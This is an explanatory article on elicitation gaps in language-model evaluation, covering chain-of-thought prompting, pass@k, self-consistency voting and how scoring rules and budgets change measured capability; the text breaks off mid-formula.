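# Elicitation gaps: how prompting methods change the measured capability of AI models

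## What a capability score measures and what an elicitation gap is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers, governments and customers judge models largely by their test scores, which also depend on the wording of the request, how many answers the model may give, how much text it may write, and how the answers are marked. *Elicitation* means everything people do after training to get a model to show what it can do on a task: prompts, repeated sampling, tools, search, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). An *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's reported score and the best score the same model reaches under a stated set of methods and a stated budget.

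According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the gains from such techniques can match those from increasing the computing power used in training five- to twentyfold.

### From text to a score

A model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is, and lowering it concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

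A model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns of this variation and gives the way a provider batches requests as one cause. It is therefore safer to think of a model as having a success rate *p* on a given question than as knowing or not knowing the answer.

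A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. A program counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests. Other benchmarks compare the output with an answer key or use a second model to grade free text.

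A *prompt* is the request given to a model. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the task, while a *few-shot* prompt also includes some worked examples. The choice between them can change what a study concludes. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a dispute over deeply nested sentences. One research team found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to its distant subject, but the team had given instructions, training and feedback only to the people. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

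### The score as a function, and the gap

We can write a score as S(M, e, B, r), where M is the model, e the prompting method (including sampling settings, tools and any feedback the model gets), B the budget and r the scoring rule. Everything except M belongs to the *protocol*, which the International Network defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". In practice, that means the prompt, sampling, number of attempts, feedback, tools, budget and scoring rule.

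The scoring rule is the easiest of these to overlook. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. They then re-marked the same outputs from the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most steeply on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models tended to reach a good answer and then revise it into a worse one. Solve rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark.

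With that notation, and with the model and scoring rule held fixed, the elicitation gap for a set of methods E and a budget B is

gap(E, B) = (the highest S(M, e, B, r) over all methods e in E) − (the reported score).

Suppose a developer reports that a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly when it gets the bare question and replies at once. Other methods give the following results (the numbers are invented):

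| Method | Tokens per question | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question (the reported score) | 200 | 40 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 1,000 | 52 |
| Most common answer among 20 reasoned ones | 20,000 | 60 |
| Search over partial solutions | 100,000 | 67 |

The gap is 12 points at 1,000 tokens per question, 20 points at 20,000 tokens, and 27 points at 100,000 tokens. If the set E contains only single prompts and no voting or search, the gap stays at 12 points at any token budget. A model's elicitation gap is therefore fully specified only when the token budget and E are both stated.

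Nobody can try every method, so a measured gap is normally a lower bound on what further effort might uncover. But it can be too high if an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, because that result partly reflects luck. The usual remedy, which the International Network also recommends, is to choose the method using one set of questions and report its score on another.

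### What a success shows and what a failure shows

The essayist Gwern, who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, wrote about this under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A child can easily fail an IQ test on purpose, or out of boredom or fear of the examiner, but can hardly ace one by accident. Similarly, GPT-3 scored below chance on a benchmark about the meaning of words in context, which looked like inability until better prompts raised its score above 70%.

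Millière and Rathkopf support the argument with a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the capacity a system has under ideal conditions, and performance, how it behaves on a given occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student can know the material but perform badly. Language models can also fail to show their competence. One cause is an irrelevant demand in the task. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose wrongly, even though it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one when tested on the sentences directly. Another cause is too little computation. Theoretical work shows that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems if it has to answer immediately, and that writing out intermediate steps removes part of that limit.

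The asymmetry between success and failure holds only when the success is reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not disprove it. The model may have guessed, seen the question in its training data, or exploited a loophole in the marking. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two of five independent runs.

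A model's failure on a single question shows very little about its capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the answer as possible causes, and treats the failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis. If a model fails a question in all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate is very probably below 3%, but only under the prompt and budget used. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have repeatedly elicited hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

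It is more or less impossible to show that a model can't do something, because there is always another prompt to try. But evidence can support or refute a narrower claim, such as "no method in this list, within this budget, gets the model above 10%", and such a claim becomes more informative as the list and the budget grow. This is the practical reason for tying the gap to stated methods and a stated budget.

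### Where a higher score comes from

Two methods may raise a score by the same amount for different reasons, so it helps to separate the effects of a better instruction, more computation, and extra information.

An instruction can improve a model's score by making it write less. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems under standard prompts. Telling the models to be brief reversed the order, and extra computation can't explain that gain because shorter answers use less of it.

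Giving a model more computation means allowing it more tokens, attempts or steps without changing the instruction. This does not help equally on every benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from one million to ten million tokens per attempt, scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on average, though their sample had only twelve problems and the gain varied considerably between models. On HealthBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to ten million tokens added only 0.3 points.

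Extra information is the source most likely to mislead a reader, because it can be mistaken for more computation. The clearest form is *oracle feedback*, which tells the model during the test whether its submitted answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25.2 points to the first-submission score when the models got this feedback, and 9.3 when they did not. Even the 9.3-point gain includes some help, because the evaluators gave credit for any correct submission and the model did not have to pick out the right one. Whether oracle feedback is fair depends on the task. A programmer can run the code to see if it works, but someone with a hard medical question has no answer key.

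Real methods often mix these sources. "Think step by step" adds only four words to the instruction, but it also makes the model write far more before it answers, so a gain may come from the added wording, the extra tokens or both.

A prompting method can also lower a score. *Caliper* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about cause and effect, compared direct answers with a step-by-step prompt on four small models. With the step-by-step prompt, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 63.2% to 16.8%, but 70.1% of its answers were invalid, so the drop isn't good evidence that reasoning made the model worse at causality. Gwern reports that GPT-3 translated French better from a zero-shot prompt than from one with ten examples, apparently because the examples looked like a story to continue. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that detailed, structured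 prompts can hinder stronger models, so a good prompt for GPT-4o may not be a good one for its successor, GPT-5.

### Many attempts: pass@k

The commonest way to report repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the share of questions on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, whether or not the model could tell which one. If the attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

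1 − (1 − p)^k.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the metric with a success rate of 25% per attempt, which gives about a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The relative gain is even larger when successes are rare. Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, had a success rate of 0.5% on one HumanEval problem that Chen and colleagues print. Over 100 attempts, its chance of writing at least one correct program is about 39%.

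The formula applies to each question separately, and applying it to a benchmark's average can greatly overestimate pass@k. For example, two models could both average 25% but have very different pass@10 scores. A model with a success rate of 0.25 on every question would have a pass@10 of 94%, while a model that always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest would stay at 25%. Real models fall between these extremes. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, whereas the formula applied to the average would predict practically 100%.

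Estimating *p* from a handful of samples and plugging it in gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew *n* = 200 samples per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of *k*-sized selections that contain no correct sample. They also found that the best temperature depends on *k*. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps when only one answer has to be right.

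Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k relies on an oracle, because the unit tests select the correct sample. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the unit tests chose among 100 samples. It solved only 44.5% when the sample chosen from the 100 was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Most of the apparent gain therefore depended on being able to recognise a correct program.

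These results are from 2021, and newer models seem to gain less from repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Averaged over six models from 2025 and 2026, the ten attempts still scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% against 41.7%) but only slightly higher on FrontierMath (65.3% against 62.5%). On all five benchmarks, the advantage of ten attempts tended to be smaller for models released later, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models scored lower with ten attempts than with one.

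### Who needs to know the gap

Developers use capability scores to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards before release. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, they often compare the new model with an earlier one they had already judged safe enough. This comparison can mislead if the elicitation gap differs between the two models, because a prompt that suits the old one could make the new one look weaker than it is. The report advises applying prompting techniques consistently and checking whether a low score reflects limited ability or a refusal to answer.

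Safety evaluators want to measure the upper end, the most a determined person could get out of the model, which depends on who that person is. The AI Security Institute, which keeps a checklist for elicitation experiments, distinguishes malicious actors by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A lone amateur and a well-funded group correspond to different values of E and B, so the same model has a different gap for each.

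A company choosing a model has less use for the maximum and mostly needs a forecast of ordinary use, based on its own staff's prompts, its own spending limit, and usually the first answer that comes back. NIST, the US standards institute, counts procurers among those who need to understand AI performance figures. A high pass@100 is worth paying for if the company can easily check a hundred answers, as it can with code that has good tests, but for legal advice it would have to pay a lawyer to read all hundred.

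## Asking for step-by-step reasoning: the 2022 zero-shot experiment and its successors

In early 2022, researchers usually showed a language model examples before giving it a problem with several steps. Jason Wei and colleagues had improved on this by including the reasoning in the example answers, so that the model copied the pattern and reasoned before answering. They called the method *chain-of-thought prompting*. Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with a single sentence: "Let's think step by step." Researchers now call this *zero-shot chain-of-thought*, and the version with examples *few-shot chain-of-thought*.

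The 2022 experiment mainly used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Google's much larger PaLM model gained about as much on GSM8K, rising from 12.5% to 43.0%, but less on MultiArith, rising from 25.5% to 66.1%.

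### The two-stage prompt

The method queries the model twice for each question. Kojima and colleagues first placed the trigger sentence at the start of the model's answer, and the model continued with its reasoning. Their software then joined the question, the trigger sentence and the reasoning into a new prompt, added a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed as the final answer. Free-form reasoning can end in any way, so the second query was needed to put the answer where a marking program could find it. In the baseline condition, the model got only the question and an answer cue, which left it little room to work anything out.

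The choice of cue could greatly affect the results. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests with two versions, one fitted to the type of question and a plain "The answer is". On MultiArith, the baseline was 17.7% with the fitted cue and 22.7% with the plain one. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the baseline was 12.7% with the fitted cue and 54.3% with the plain one, while the step-by-step scores were 54.8% and 52.3%. Step-by-step reasoning therefore raised the score by 42 points with the fitted cue and lowered it by 2 with the plain one. Random guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong form more than factual errors.

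The gains also depended on the task and the model. Accuracy at joining the last letters of four names rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy hardly changed on two sets of easy arithmetic problems that do not need several steps. Of the 17 models in the study, the smaller ones gained little or nothing.

### Which sentences worked

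Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. Some encouraged reasoning, some were misleading and some had nothing to do with the task. These are ten of them, with the baseline for comparison:

| Start of the model's answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
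| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| Baseline (answer cue only) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt did not help, so the gain does not come from extra words alone. It also doesn't require an explicit instruction to reason, since the single word "First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step." A plausible explanation is that a worked solution follows more naturally from "First," than from a remark about the weather. The prompt that told the model to reach an incorrect answer may have scored low simply because the model followed the instruction.

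The wording made a large difference even among the sentences that encouraged reasoning. An evaluator who picked "The answer is after the proof." would have measured a gain of 28 points, compared with the 61 that Kojima and colleagues measured with their best sentence. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a better sentence by looking for the phrase that made correct chains of reasoning most probable. It began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then mentioned being sure of the right answer. This phrase raised the scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

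### One sentence against worked examples

Kojima and colleagues also ran text-davinci-002 with the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written:

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning, plus the sentence | 92.8 | 51.5 |

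Most of the benefit of the examples came from the reasoning in them, since eight examples with only answers did far worse than one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning and no examples. But good examples that included reasoning beat that sentence by 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K.

The few-shot examples had to suit the task, however. When Kojima and colleagues took them from CommonsenseQA, whose questions are multiple-choice, accuracy on MultiArith was only 27.0%. Unlike few-shot examples, which a person has to write for each kind of question, "Let's think step by step" works unchanged on many kinds.

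### Why written steps help

Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that what people call reasoning in a transformer is one pass through a stack of layers, repeated for each new token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Each layer can do many things in parallel, but it can build only on what earlier layers have computed. If a model with L layers must answer immediately, it can perform a chain of at most about L operations that each depend on the one before, however hard the question is.

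Writing tokens before the answer removes this limit, because each token becomes input to the next pass. With T such tokens, the chain can be about (T + 1) × L layers long.

One GSM8K problem asks what 16 glasses cost if one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The cheaper glass costs $3, so a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64. To answer immediately, the model has to do the whole calculation before it writes its first token. If it writes down the steps, it can refer back to the $3 when it calculates the price of a pair. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as splitting a problem into steps so small that none of them needs reasoning.

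The extra passes allow a longer calculation but don't guarantee one. Anand and colleagues warn that written reasoning can contain invented justifications or after-the-fact rationalisations of an answer.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that bears on this explanation by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. On mathematics problems, a model first wrote its plan as a short Python program. It then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. Working through the plan added much more, especially on problems with a lot of calculation, and the interpreter did better still in most cases. This result is expected if the written steps mainly supply serial computation, because each result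 in a calculation depends on the one before.

### Finding the reasoning without a prompt

If writing out the steps improves a model's answers, any other way of getting the model to write them should help too. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this by leaving the prompt unchanged and changing how the software picks tokens. They gave models only the question, in a question-and-answer format. They then took each of the ten most likely first tokens and decoded greedily from there, producing ten different responses.

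On the glasses problem, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00" under greedy decoding. Several of the other responses also gave 60. But when the model started with the tenth most likely token, it wrote "We can calculate", worked through the discount and arrived at $64.

The software still has to pick that response out of the ten, and taking the most common answer would not have worked here. Wang and Zhou noticed that models were more certain of their final answer when they had reasoned first. They measured this certainty by taking, for each token of the answer, the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, and averaging:

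Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Δ was 0.029 for the greedy "$60.00" and 0.994 for the reasoned $64. In the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the responses with the highest Δ contained written reasoning.

Choosing among responses by Δ raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% without changing the prompt. The zero-shot sentence did better, at 75.1%, and combining the two methods reached 87.0% when Δ was summed over responses with the same answer. With the smaller Mistral-7B, the new decoding did better than the sentence, scoring 25.1% compared with 17.5%. The new decoding needs ten responses per question, so it takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

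Wang and Zhou conclude that for school mathematics and simple commonsense questions, prompts mostly elicit reasoning the model could already produce. But on artificial tasks, correct chains of reasoning became rare once a solution needed three or more steps. The decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94% when the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. On tasks like these, worked examples seem to teach the model a procedure, and a method that only searches among the model's own first words can't replace them.

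### Which tasks gain

Chain-of-thought prompting soon spread far beyond arithmetic, and Sprague and colleagues examined whether it helped on these other tasks. They screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (which a simple program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without. They do not count this small difference as a success, because written reasoning uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount.

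Published papers differ in their prompts and scoring, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, while scores on commonsense and reading comprehension questions changed little or not at all.

The clearest evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. Because this split partly depends on what the model wrote, it can't be used to decide in advance when to ask for reasoning. But it shows that a small average gain on MMLU can be misleading, since it may combine a large gain on calculations with almost none on the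 rest.

### Models that reason anyway

Developers have since trained models on large amounts of written reasoning. Many models now write out steps even when the prompt contains only the question, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long reasoning before every answer. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested how much asking for step-by-step reasoning still helps, posing each question 25 times. According to a summary in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), the prompt still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but had a negligible effect on reasoning models.

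Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found a similar split on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For eight models without a reasoning mode switched on, a step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. Four prompts that were more elaborate, such as one asking the model to plan first, did about equally well. For four reasoning models with open weights (trained parameters anyone can download), none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

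Whether the model reasoned at all did matter. Turning on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added 0.5 to 2.1 points.

Worked examples have fared worse than the sentence. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three mid-sized models from 2024 on GSM8K. The last two columns give the best score across different numbers of examples:

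| Model | Question only (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Human-written examples (%) | Model-written examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, which its developers trained specifically for mathematics, scored almost 10 points lower with human-written examples than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that already has its own way of working by making it imitate someone else's style and format. Llama, which had no special training for reasoning, gained 14 points from the sentence and 13 from human-written examples.

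Developers still often use few-shot chains for their official scores. Mathstral's official GSM8K score was 77.1%, 9 points below what the model reached with one sentence and no examples. Few-shot chains were the stronger method in 2022, but they understate what some newer models can do.

Marking can also distort these comparisons. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for a number after four hash signs, the benchmark's own answer format. It scored 86.9% when a further prompt asked it to state only its final number.

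### A baseline that already contains reasoning

A step-by-step prompt may bring only a small gain because written steps no longer matter, or because the model writes them with or without the prompt. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, give strong evidence for the second explanation. They switched off the built-in reasoning of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, and it still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended mathematics problems.

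To stop such reasoning, Lei and colleagues wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the point where the answer had to go, and graded the first answer the model gave. Average accuracy across four models fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended mathematics, but only from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions. The 51-point drop probably overstates somewhat how much the steps help, since some responses left the answer box empty or unfinished, and corrections made later in a response did not count.

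Ariel and colleagues studied how this affects measured gains. They gave 36 models the same questions in three ways. The first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second, which they call the requested baseline, asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, they started the answer for the model and cut off its output after 16 tokens, which is long enough for most answers but too short for reasoning.

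Models often did not follow the request to answer without working. The 29 smaller open-weight models gave answers longer than 16 tokens to 43% of GSM8K questions, and 63% of a checked sample of these long answers contained reasoning. A third of answers were long even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", compared with nearly all when the prompt did not mention working.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics questions, its accuracy with step-by-step prompting was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. A user who would otherwise ask for just the answer can expect a gain of about 3 points from the prompt. The 16-point difference is closer to how much written reasoning improves the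 model's accuracy, but it is inexact because starting and cutting off a reply can also change how a model answers.

Ariel and colleagues' data also help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the reasoning steps. When they varied the sentence asking for a final answer, accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six versions. Requested answers changed more, and were more accurate when the wording led a model to write more. But on GSM8K, the share of answers containing an actual reasoning step explained the differences between models better than the share of long answers did.

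Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16, including the one by Meincke and colleagues, did nothing to prevent reasoning in the baseline. Switching between baselines that allow reasoning and ones that prevent it reversed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought prompting in about one pair in five. So part of the reported decline in the technique's benefit comes from baselines that now include reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid with the newest models because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

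### The gap in 2022 and now

In 2022, testing text-davinci-002 with bare questions greatly underestimated its arithmetic ability. Adding the step-by-step sentence raised its score by 61 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K, but this was still an underestimate. The best single prompt that Kojima and colleagues tried scored 14 points higher than the sentence alone on MultiArith and 11 higher on GSM8K. With PaLM, taking the most common answer from many reasoned responses scored 23 points higher than the sentence alone on MultiArith and 27 higher on GSM8K.

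The gap between single prompts is now much smaller, at least on school mathematics. In the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, the best set of examples beat the step-by-step sentence by 3.0 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, and no set beat it for Mathstral. For the reasoning models that Preet and colleagues tested, adding the sentence raised scores by half a point at most, so a plain question elicited nearly as much as this kind of prompt could.

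A plain question may still not get everything out of a model. If a reasoning model solves a hard problem from one simple prompt, that shows only that the prompt was enough for that problem. Measuring how many more problems the model would solve with voting, search or tools takes a second run on the same questions with one of those methods. GSM8K is also a poor benchmark for finding a larger gap, because Qwen2.5-7B already answers 90.9% of its questions correctly with the step-by-step sentence, so no method could add more than 9.1 points.

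## Voting over many answers: self-consistency on arithmetic word problems

Asking a model the same question again is a simple way to look for capability that a single response doesn't show. With sampling, each run produces a different chain of reasoning, often with a different final answer. *Self-consistency* means sampling several reasoned answers to one question and returning the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without changing the model or the prompt.

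### The algorithm and its first results

The method has four steps:

1. Give the model the question, preceded by worked examples that include reasoning.
2. Sample *m* complete responses independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each response. For arithmetic, the program took the first number after "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one, ignoring the reasoning.

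In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find how far he traveled between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled response, it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more than incorrect chains do.

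They sampled 40 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results. The baseline was a single greedy chain prompted with the same worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the single chain and then for the vote. The two code-davinci models are versions of GPT-3, SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

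| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 12.6 → 19.4 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 10.7 → 15.0 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 51.8 → 75.7 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6 → 23.4 | 39.8 → 54.5 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 59.5 → 82.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 94.7 → 99.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 86.8 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 |

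Gains were mostly smaller outside arithmetic. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. UL2 scored 0.0% at joining the last letters of four names, with or without voting, because voting can't select an answer the model almost never gives.

Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten responses. Sampling different chains of reasoning also helped much more than other sources of variety. When Wang and colleagues put the worked examples in 40 different orders and took a vote over the greedy answers, LaMDA's GSM8K score rose only from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

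Voting also helped when PaLM was given only the step-by-step sentence and no worked examples. Testing with a single chain can even make reasoning seem to lower accuracy when reasoning with a vote raises it. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain of reasoning and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

### When the majority is right

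Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability *p* on each independent attempt. With an odd number *n* of votes, the majority is right whenever more than half of the attempts are right. The probability of that is the sum of

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

over every *j* greater than n/2. For p = 0.6 and five votes, the chance of exactly three right answers is 0.346, of four 0.259 and of five 0.078. They add up to 0.683, so five votes do better than one attempt. For p = 0.4 the situation is reversed, and the majority is right with probability 0.317, which is worse than one attempt.

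As *n* grows, the share of correct votes settles near *p*, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right if *p* is above one half and wrong if *p* is below it. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

A benchmark mixes both kinds of question. Imagine a test on which a model has p = 0.6 for 70% of the questions and p = 0.4 for the other 30%:

| Method | Score where p = 0.6 (%) | Score where p = 0.4 (%) | Whole test (%) |
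|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Five votes | 68.3 | 31.7 | 57.3 |
| 25 votes | 84.6 | 15.4 | 63.8 |
| Unlimited votes | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |
| pass@5 | 99.0 | 92.2 | 97.0 |

The same model can therefore score 54%, 57%, 70% or 97% on the same questions. An evaluator who tried only five votes would measure an elicitation gap of 3 points and might conclude that voting hardly matters, but the gap with unlimited votes is 16 points.

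The 97% is almost no evidence of the model's ability, because tossing a coin five times per question would include the right answer on 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%, of the questions. Pass@k has the same weakness on any test with few possible answers. Five random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 76% of the time, and twenty do so 99.7% of the time. Pass@k is more informative when the answer is a program or a proof, which random guessing will practically never produce.

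The single-attempt score does not determine the score that voting can reach. If the model had p = 0.54 on every question, it would again score 54% with one attempt, but unlimited votes would raise that to 100%. More votes can also lower a score. On a test where half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.45, one attempt scores 67.5%, five votes score 69.9%, and unlimited votes score 50%. As votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions quickly nears 100%, while accuracy on the others slowly falls toward zero.

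### More than two possible answers

Arithmetic word problems have many possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common one. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and each of seven wrong numbers 10% of the time, the right number will win given enough votes, even though 70% of the individual responses are wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that voting accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, and that further sampling cannot raise it above that limit. They measured the limit using 256 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%, because on many problems the wrong answers were scattered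 enough for a minority of correct ones to win.

The number of votes needed depends on the margin Δ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. After *n* votes, the right answer leads by about nΔ on average, while random variation in the lead grows only in proportion to √n. The lead becomes dependable once nΔ is larger than √n, which means that *n* has to exceed roughly 1/Δ². Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove that

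n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

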